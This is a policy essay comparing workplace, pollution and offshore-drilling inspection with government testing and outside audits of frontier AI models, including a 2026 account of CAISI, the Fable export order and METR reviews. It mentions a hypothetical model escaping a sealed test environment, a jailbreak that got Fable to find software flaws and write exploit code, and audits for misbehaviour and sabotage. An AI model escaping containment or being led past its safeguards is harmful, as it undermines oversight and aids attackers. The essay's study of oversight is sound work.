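### What an inspector needs

An inspector needs access to the place where the dangerous work happens, preferably while it is happening, and enough skill to recognise a fault that nobody points out. The inspector also needs a specific standard to apply. If the rule is that every saw must have a guard, the inspector knows what counts as a violation and the employer knows what to fix, but they would have to argue about what an instruction to "be safe" requires.

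The expected penalty has to exceed the company's cost of obeying. Suppose a repair costs $200,000, the fine for not making it is $1 million, and the company has a 10 per cent chance of ever having to pay. The expected fine is $100,000, so ignoring the rule is cheaper. Doubling either the fine or the chance of paying it would only make the two costs equal.

Finally, inspectors have to be independent of the industry, where they may have worked before and may hope to work again. They also have to be independent of the politicians who set their agency's budget and who may want the industry to grow.

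### Injuries in California

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to go where something has just gone wrong. Inspected workplaces therefore look more dangerous than others. Injuries also usually fall after a bad year whether or not an inspector visits, which can make a useless inspection look effective.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency avoided both problems by choosing some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms that the agency had picked with 409 eligible firms it had not picked, matched by industry, region and number of employees. The study counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own safety logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs,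 which can look like more injuries.

Inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs than the comparison firms. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) estimated that each inspection saved very roughly $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings.

The inspected firms were no more likely to close, and the researchers detected no effect on jobs, pay or sales. However, the sales data are consistent with anything from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, so a moderate loss remains possible. The study covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees, and it could not measure how much the threat of inspection makes other firms more careful.

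A later study of OSHA, the federal safety agency, had a similar result. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that randomly assigned inspections reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent over the next five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where a visit would help most. The choice matters because OSHA is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1 per cent of them, according to Conversable Economist (2024).

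### Pollution in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers and the pollution regulator tested the effect of more frequent inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that 481 of 960 highly polluting plants were randomly assigned to a treatment group and the other 479 were kept for comparison. Each treated plant was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The regulator could not choose which treated plants got the extra visits.

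*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that compliance rose only slightly when the number of inspections more than doubled. Random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than inspections that officials had chosen themselves.

The researchers then built a mathematical model of how the regulator chose which plants to inspect, and estimated its main quantities from the experiment. When the choice was left to officials, they visited half the plants less than once a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. In the model's simulations, an inspection that officials chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. But officials had poor information about which plants were polluting, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

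### Why the results differ

The California study compared firms that got a random visit with firms that did not, whereas the Gujarat study measured the effect of adding visits when officials already concentrated on the plants they suspected most. Many of the extra visits therefore went to plants that officials had reason to leave alone. Duflo and colleagues favour this explanation, and their model supports it.

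The difference may also depend on who benefits from fixing the problem. A safer workshop saves its owner money. Using an insurer's estimates, Levine calculated that each California inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000. But when a factory treats its waste, it pays for the equipment and its neighbours get the benefit. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme showed the same pattern, with fewer accidents but no faster fall in emissions. Neither inspection study tested this explanation, so it is less certain than the first.

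Gujarat's penalties may have mattered too. The regulator could close a plant, cut off its utilities or force it to install equipment. These drastic measures suit an extreme polluter better than a plant slightly over the limit, so an inspector who finds a moderate violation may have no fitting penalty to threaten.

### The agency that oversaw Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The rig's regulator was the Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior. The agency inspected offshore operations, but it also leased out the seabed and collected the government's share of the revenue.

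The US agency that inspected offshore oil facilities had too few staff. The Department of the Interior's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), an internal review that drew on interviews with more than 140 employees, counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, compared with five for 23 facilities on the Pacific coast. The agency's staff had shrunk by 36 per cent since 1983, while offshore oil production had nearly tripled. Companies could also call one district office after another until they found an engineer who would approve a request.

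Hiring more inspectors with the same training would not have been enough, because the agency also lacked expertise. Almost half the inspectors who answered a survey thought their training was insufficient. The agency had no certification exam, although its onshore sister agency required one after more than a year of training. Some inspectors relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they had come to check. The national commission on the spill concluded that even with money and political support, the agency would have lacked people with the expertise to enforce stricter rules. The blog post *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011) reprints the passage. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said the regulators were "consistently outmatched" (KUNC, 2011).

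Inspectors who did find a violation had little leverage over the operator. The maximum fine was $35,000 per violation per day, while many operators were spending $500,000 to $1 million a day to run a facility. In 2009, inspectors issued 2,298 citations and referred 87 of them for fines. The agency collected $919,000 that year, or about $400 per citation. Its strongest enforcement tool was an order to stop production, which could cost a large facility as much in a day as the whole industry paid in fines in a year.

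Inspectors rarely arrived unannounced, partly because coast guard security rules required 24 hours' notice at some facilities. Several inspectors said that operators stopped work in certain areas while an inspector was on board.

### Who had captured it?

After the spill, many people blamed regulatory capture, a charge that *Captured by Disaster* (Carrigan 2014) re-examined. An inspector can be captured without being bribed if he comes to see the job as his former colleagues in the industry do, depends on them for information, or wants to avoid a quarrel.

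There was evidence that some inspectors had grown too close to the industry they regulated. The Department of the Interior's inspector general found that staff regulating offshore rigs from the Lake Charles district had accepted gifts from oil companies. Their manager explained that inspectors and oil workers "skeet shoot together", according to Time's *The Minerals Management Service*. Most of the inspectors interviewed for the department's review said that companies often pressed them to play down violations. Workers told them that a citation would cost somebody a bonus. One inspector arrived on a platform and found that the company had flown in his brother to act as its compliance officer.

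The most notorious misconduct, however, happened elsewhere in the agency. The employees who had sexual relationships with oil company staff worked in a revenue collection programme of about 50 people, and Carrigan points out that the agency's revenue side was separate from the regulators in location and function. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) summarises his argument that commentators gave too much weight to the agency's internal conflicts and too little to pressure from Congress, presidents and the public to produce more oil.

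Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* counts the congressional hearings at which the agency's staff testified, excluding those on its budget. Between 1982 and 1995, 22 of 77 dealt substantially with regulation. In the 14 years before the spill, only one of 41 did, and it was mainly about drilling on land. Public opinion had also shifted. In 1990, Americans told Gallup by nearly four to one that protecting the environment should come before economic growth. By early 2010, growth was ahead by 15 percentage points.

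An agency that gives way to the companies it inspects has a different problem from one that follows the wishes of elected politicians, even if inspections on an oil platform look the same in both cases. Rotating inspectors between sites, as the nuclear and mining regulators do, may help them resist pressure from companies, but it doesn't address pressure from a legislature that wants more drilling. The two pressures can also reinforce each other, since the industry lobbies the legislature. The commission traced the agency's failings to companies, members of Congress and several administrations, all of which had opposed or failed to support stricter rules and better funding.

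The government responded by breaking up the agency, so that rig inspectors and revenue collectors would no longer share an employer. The commission had criticised combining the two jobs for giving the agency a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", as Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports. Carrigan found that agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse on average, but that this break-up changed little in how the staff worked together. By March 2011, the public had returned to its earlier view of growth and the environment, and by 2012 the pattern of congressional hearings looked much as it had before the spill.

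### What carries over to AI

Offshore drilling rules fell behind over about 15 years as the industry moved into deep water. An AI inspector would have to keep up with models that change from month to month. A report on one version may be little help in judging the next, so the inspector would need ongoing access to the company's work. The Department of the Interior suggested similar access for oil rigs, including live data from operators' cameras and blowout-prevention equipment. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be test logs and records of what internal models are doing.

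The California result also depended partly on the quality of the rules that inspectors enforced. As Levine argues, if those rules had been costly and useless, enforcing them would have burdened firms without preventing injuries. AI has no comparable body of tested rules. An inspector can establish that a model escaped from a sealed environment in two runs out of fifty, but may have no agreed limit to compare that with. There is therefore no good reason to expect AI inspections to cut harm by the same 9 per cent.

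AI is easier to inspect in one respect, because a government could put staff in every frontier developer, whereas OSHA has to choose among millions of workplaces. Inspectors would still have to decide which models and records to examine, and the Gujarat study is a reason to let them follow their suspicions instead of a fixed timetable. They need good information to know what to suspect, so incident reports and whistleblowers are valuable.

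AI developers' incentives look more like those in Gujarat than those in California, because most of the damage from a severe AI accident would fall on outsiders. In the earlier example of a postponed launch, the firm would wait only if the expected fine exceeded $2.85 billion. An order blocking the release would not require the regulator to get that figure right. Similarly, an order to stop production worked offshore where fines did not.

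### The argument for public examiners

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, make the most detailed case for having government staff examine AI models directly. They compared nine inspection and audit systems, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. For each, they rated how severe and uncertain the risks were, how hard it was to verify safety, and how sensitive the information was. Governments did more of the checking themselves where these ratings were high and a few companies dominated the market. Private firms did most of the checking where the risks were well understood and there were many products to check, as with radio devices.

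They conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings or might reveal how to build a weapon. Private auditors under public supervision could check a developer's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that need no special access.

The study also estimates how many people this would take. A longer version, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), counts the US government staff who do such work in other industries and scales those numbers to an American AI industry with $25 billion in revenue.

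| Industry | Government staff | Scaled to AI | Share who are technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

Stein and colleagues conclude from the more critical industries that a country like the United States would need hundreds of examiners. They acknowledge that this scaling is crude. The estimate would double if the AI industry's revenue doubled, even if the number of developers and models stayed the same.

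An estimate based on workload gives a similar answer. The study assumes that testing a model for a single threat could take up to a dozen people. If six developers each released four important models a year, and a dozen examiners spent four weeks on each of five threats per model, the work would take 5,760 person-weeks, or about 128 examiners working 45 weeks a year. If each developer released a new version every month and each version needed the full set of tests, it would take 384 examiners.

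A bigger weakness is that the study describes how governments divide the work but doesn't measure which division makes people safer. Offshore drilling was dangerous and hard to verify, and a public body inspected it poorly. The comparison supports using public examiners where secrecy and independence matter most, but it does not show that they will be competent.

### Could a government hire them?

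The most common objection to government inspection of AI is that people able to test a frontier model can earn far more by building one. The Minerals Management Service shows how a government can fail to compete for skilled staff. It had no formal programme for recruiting or keeping good inspectors, paid them nothing extra for hazardous work, and offered them no promotion beyond the district office. Because it had no proper training of its own, it tended to hire people who had already worked in the industry.

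However, the figures for aviation and medical devices show that governments can employ well over a thousand people in a technical field, most of them specialists. Those agencies do not face the same gap in pay, but three hundred AI examiners at $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, a small sum for a national government. Civil service pay scales are a greater obstacle than the total cost, but a legislature can exempt an agency from them. Even with higher pay, examiners might still leave, or go easy on a company they hope to join.

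Not every examiner has to be a leading AI researcher. Security specialists and biologists could do part of the work, and checking a developer's procedures takes different skills. To fill the remaining gaps, Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms whom the government could call on at short notice. They also suggest joint teams that include senior people from the developer. Such teams would know the model well, but officials who could not follow the tests without help would be relying on the company to explain its own technology, as the inspectors in the Gulf did.

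## What happened when governments tested AI models themselves?

Britain and the United States have both hired people who can test a frontier model properly. Unlike many of the oil inspectors in the Gulf, these testers understand what they are examining. But no law requires a developer to give them access to its models or to act on what they find.

### Two testing offices

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards laboratory. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed early in President Trump's second term. Its staff test American models before release under voluntary agreements, give the developers feedback, and evaluate foreign models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no statute sets out these duties, and neither developers nor other federal agencies have to listen to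 CAISI.

Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' consent and has no regulatory powers, but it is much bigger. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives a funding ratio of about eight to one because it counts only CAISI's $10 million annual allocation, not its share of a two-year loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. With the loan, CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, a tenth of the earlier estimate for three hundred examiners.

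Anthropic has promised US government testers early access to its models and their safeguards, computing power for their tests, and staff to work with them. The list does not include internal logs, where testers would look for something like the two escapes in fifty runs in the earlier example.

The British institute has a better published record than CAISI. Besides the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, it found several of the vulnerabilities listed in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and in Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, according to Transformer. Neither card credits CAISI with finding any. This is weak evidence about CAISI's skill, since developers decide what goes into a system card and CAISI may have reported faults privately. CAISI's staff include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer rates its technical talent among the strongest in Washington.

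The British testers also have better access to people in power. They work with the National Cyber Security Centre, and their chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI's standing inside its own government soon got much worse.

### Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Attackers could use these flaws to break in, so Anthropic limited the model to selected defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing.

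The Trump administration had until then mostly left AI developers alone. It now wanted to see powerful models early, but it was also disrupting CAISI, the office that tested them. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for security tests before release. By 11 May the announcement was no longer on the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

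On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes how the government would review models under the order. Agencies had until 1 August to design classified tests of a model's hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models crossed it. A developer could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help select.

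The executive order expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. They add that a company that does not take part may still be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts or seeking early access to other developers' models.

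An earlier draft had allowed a 90-day window. David Sacks, who had left his White House post but kept his influence, dropped his opposition once officials shortened it, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The threshold also concerns only hacking, so a model that was poor at breaking into computers but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model.

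### CAISI stops publishing

The following week, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. The story, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed sources. AP also found in November that the centre had stopped publishing.

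The halt to publication is better established than a halt to testing or other work, on which accounts conflict. Dean Ball, a former White House staff member who now works at OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period and could not even talk to other agencies. The Journal's sources said CAISI was still evaluating models and coordinating with agencies, and Transformer's sources also said testing had continued.

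OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, lobbied for the centre to have more money and responsibility. The likely alternative was review by security agencies, which might be more willing to delay a launch and less willing to explain why.

### The Fable order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic switched off both versions for everyone after it received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

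Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not apply to citizens or lawful residents of the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. They lost access because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Accounts that describe a ban on foreigners or a government shutdown are therefore not quite right.

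The government did not publish the letter, so lawyers at first had to guess at its legal basis. According to Lawfare, export law gave the department at least a plausible case. Bloomberg printed the text on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses these to tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. According to Just Security, the bureau has often sent them about semiconductor exports to China. This one cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence services.

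The letter fit poorly with the military intelligence rule, which concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, even though the user receives only the model's answers and never its weights. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau had none. The government might answer that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that argument a stretch, because the bureau does not treat potential access alone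 as a release of a technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

The government had seen a method, discovered by Amazon researchers, for getting past Fable's safeguards. Using it, the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, and the government has not published its own evidence.

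The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked who had done the analysis, he named CAISI. But Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, though it seems to have tested the model a few days before the order. Kessler also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not needed to approve the letter, whereas they would have reviewed an ordinary licence application.

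The Commerce Department ended the restriction in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable, and Fable's users began to regain access the next day. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal. No export controls remained, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other organisations could use Mythos.

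Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI was no longer publishing, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's account of its opinion. If CAISI did think well of the old safeguards, its view also fits poorly with Kessler's account of where the analysis came from.

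### GPT-5.6 and a hidden review process

On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and said it would release the model first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' names with the government, while Ghaffary and Eastland write that the administration had approved them. OpenAI complied with the request but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The administration later approved the model.

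Both cases came before the review process in the June order existed. Officials finished the process on time, by 1 August, and briefed companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand. The process was expected to resemble the evaluations already under way. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it.

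The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration still refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A developer left out of the August briefing could therefore struggle to decide whether to volunteer, because it would not know what that would involve.

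CAISI also moved closer to the president. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House to work under Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. AP reported in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre had no permanent leader. Some people thought the move would bring the centre influence and money, while critics feared that political staff would soften its findings.

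### Licensing without a rulebook

When Trump signed the June order, Ball argued that its voluntary programme would in practice be a compulsory licensing system. By late June he thought events had proved him right. His main complaint in Hyperdimensional is that nobody, including the officials who gave permission, knew what a developer had to do to get it. He expected that, without a standard, officials would refuse every request to release a model as capable as Mythos to the public.

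He thinks such delays are expensive because developers recover much of a model's training cost in its first few months, before rivals catch up. He also argues that delays make safety work harder, since a developer learns how well its safeguards perform only when very large numbers of people use them. He fears that if only government-approved companies can use the best models, power will concentrate among those who already have plenty.

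Ball says his essay does not give OpenAI's view, but OpenAI had a model under restriction when he wrote it. He does say the administration was right to think something had to be done, and he considers its security concerns serious.

His prediction of constant refusals soon failed, as the government cleared Fable before the end of June. But the way it did so supports his main complaint. It published no standard, and Anthropic got permission by negotiating. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order. After seeing a competitor lose its best model for more than two weeks, a developer that hears this has good reason to treat a government request as mandatory.

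Fable legally required a licence, though only for foreign users. GPT-5.6 did not, because OpenAI could lawfully have refused. Ball's description therefore fits the pressure on developers better than the law. That gap is a problem because a company that gives way to pressure has no formal decision to challenge.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, is more worried about the government's competence and independence. It notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the bodies responsible for the new tests, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury, which seemed to be filling the gap, knew about threats to banks but lacked the expertise to lead on AI. The June order also did not specify who would decide if testers and a developer still disagreed after 30 days. The institute wants Congress to set standards and create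 and fund an independent authority.

It also fears improper influence. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after their contract dispute. The Fable order raised the question of whether that quarrel had played a part, though the administration's allies denied it. Days earlier, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. No public evidence shows that this happened to Anthropic, but outsiders cannot tell a sound decision from a vindictive one when officials keep their reasons secret.

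### What only the state can do

A good reply to these critics is that an auditor can measure how well a model breaks into computers, but only the government knows which systems foreign intelligence services are trying to enter and which of its own defences are weak. A bypass that is trivial against one target might be disastrous against another. Officials cannot publish all of this information without helping attackers, so part of any government test of hacking ability probably has to stay secret.

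The government can also act fast, which matters a lot when hostile users may already be using a model. It stopped foreign access to Fable three days after the release. An auditor with no legal powers could only have advised Anthropic to stop it, and a legislature would have needed months.

Suppose officials hear of a bypass and think there is a 5 per cent chance that it unlocks a model's most dangerous abilities. If it does, attackers could cause $10 billion of damage in the next week, so the expected damage is 0.05 × $10 billion, or $500 million. Stopping the model for that week would cost its users and owner $200 million. The officials should stop it because the expected damage is greater than the cost, even though the bypass probably doesn't unlock those abilities.

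Now suppose two days of tests show that cheaper models can do the same things, and the chance falls to 0.5 per cent. The expected damage from another week of access is then $50 million, and the officials should restore access. These figures are invented, but they show why a power to act on thin evidence should come with a way to correct mistakes soon afterwards. The Fable restriction lasted 18 days, and in that time the Glasswing partners also lost access to Mythos, which they had been using to defend their own systems.

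The argument from secret knowledge is harder to apply to Fable. The only publicly known evidence came from a private company's researchers, and Anthropic could reproduce it without classified information. Officials may have known more. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

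### Which faults belong to inspection?

Any government that inspects models would face some of these problems. Before Fable launched, Anthropic, the US government, the British institute and several private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a new bypass within days, though Anthropic described it as minor. No team of examiners can try everything that millions of users will try. Testers who depend on a developer's consent can also lose their access, and a publicly funded office is always open to political pressure.

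Other problems came from the administration's choices rather than from inspection itself. It dismissed a qualified director after four days, stopped publishing assessments, took down the testing agreements and limited its main testing office to $15 million. Britain's institute also lacks legal power, but with steadier support it has kept finding faults that developers acknowledge.

The British institute cannot order a developer to withdraw a model, so its record shows only that a government can find faults well, not that British ministers would have handled a Fable case better. The American cases come closest to testing the power to order a withdrawal, but they involve only two models in one summer under one administration.

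If a president can remove an inspectorate's staff or take direct control of it, its design is to blame as well as the people in office. Transformer describes a bill in Congress that would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its budget to $20 million. The bill would make the office harder to abolish, but it would not require anyone to follow its advice.

### Criteria, reasons and appeals

With published criteria, Anthropic would have known before the launch whether a narrow bypass was grounds for withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score a jailbreak on four things: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is sound.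 It might have scored higher on ease of use, since by Anthropic's account it mainly involved asking the model to read code and fix the flaws.

A government should be wary of adopting a scale that the developers wrote, but it could publish its own threshold while keeping the test questions and the list of sensitive targets secret. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department's export rules already include a category that the department could use for this. Ball warns that a standard written in June might be out of date by September. That is a reason to revise the standard often, and developers could still plan around one that changes every few months.

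Written reasons would probably have shortened the dispute. If the letter had described the bypass, Anthropic could have begun comparing Fable with other models that evening, and officials could have responded directly to its results. Officials could have shared any classified reasons with company staff who had security clearances. A short public summary would also have helped other developers check their safeguards for the same weakness.

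An appeal need not have delayed the first order, because the model could have stayed off while a panel with technical expertise heard both sides. The restriction could have ended after a week or two unless the government justified it. Instead, Anthropic sent a co-founder, Tom Brown, to negotiate, and Transformer reports that the treasury secretary and the president's chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion, could get that kind of attention, but a small developer with the same evidence might not have got a meeting.

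## How does a third-party audit of an AI developer work?

In the Fable dispute, Anthropic published its own tests of the bypass, and the government published no evidence. An outside auditor with access to the model and the company's records could have given a third account. The value of an auditor's report depends on what the auditor saw and what it is allowed to publish.

### Checking a claim and judging a practice

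An auditor can check whether a company's claims are true, or judge whether its practices are good enough. Brundage and colleagues include both in their definition of an audit, but the two need different evidence.

Suppose the developer in the server example says it ran the test fifty times, saw two escapes, and had a senior safety officer review them before the launch. An auditor can confirm this from logs, calendars and an interview with the officer. But the auditor needs a standard independent of the developer's claim to judge whether fifty runs were enough and whether anyone should release a model that escapes in 4 per cent of runs.

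A developer can therefore describe a bad practice truthfully. This is a danger in AI because the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied scored poorly. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework might correctly report full compliance even if the framework requires very little.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor and the developer first agree on which risks, models and parts of the company the audit will cover. A company can weaken an audit at this point without hiding anything. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let METR look for misbehaviour in a single training run, its largest using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed something broader. Brundage and colleagues want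 auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. They also want auditors to list in the report what they left out and why.

Next, the auditor needs a standard, which may be a law, an industry code or the developer's own framework. The auditor should decide what will count as a pass before seeing any results. Frontier AI has no agreed, detailed criteria. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards even for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. For now, an auditor often starts from the developer's own argument. When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, it examines each major claim and asks, among other things, whether the company has given adequate information to support it.

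The developer then gives the auditor access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access adds all of them. Auditors also need a version without safeguards, to learn what a user could do after getting past them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which weakens their conclusions. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

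Deep access makes the auditor a target for thieves, so auditors may have to work on the developer's premises or on its computers. METR disclosed in its *Updates* in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

During testing, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests to check the reported results, then runs new ones. It keeps the new questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model to answer them. It also has to confirm that the model being tested is the one customers use. In the server example, an auditor might rebuild the sealed environment to find out whether the test was faulty, run the test several hundred times, and look for the same behaviour in unrelated tasks.

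No test can show why a company decided to launch, so the auditor also reads minutes, release checklists and incident reports, and interviews staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks the interviews matter most. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports his view that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, because "these auditors need access to people, primarily". In the server example, only the staff could tell an auditor whether the executives had heard from both halves of the safety team. It also matters who picks the interviewees. OpenAI will choose which of its employees the evaluators from Apollo Research may speak to, while METR wants private interviews.

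The auditor then drafts its findings, and the developer may correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want the final record to include the company's objections, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, they want the auditor to count that against it, as financial auditors do. METR sent the participating companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. But participation was voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn halfway through.

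After an audit finds a fault, the developer should fix it and the auditor should check the result. METR (2026) reviewed the version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February, then reviewed a revised version it received on 3 March. It published both reviews with an account of the differences. However, Anthropic had revised its written case that the model was safe, not the model itself. A better argument is useful to readers but does not reduce the risk. If the fault is in the model or its safeguards, the auditor has to repeat the test that exposed it.

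Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a redacted version or a summary that the auditor attests is fair. Either public version should state the audit's scope, its conclusions, how much confidence readers can place in them, and any reservations the auditor has.

The last step is to repeat the audit. Yearly or half-yearly audits are enough for a company's management, which changes slowly, but a new model or a serious incident should prompt an immediate review, and software can continuously monitor a model's behaviour for changes. Brundage and colleagues also want a favourable conclusion to lapse automatically when something it relied on changes, such as the model version or filter settings.

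### Beyond the released product

An auditor can correctly assess everything it examines and still be wrong about the developer if it treats one part of the developer as representative of the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and focus mainly on four ways it can happen.

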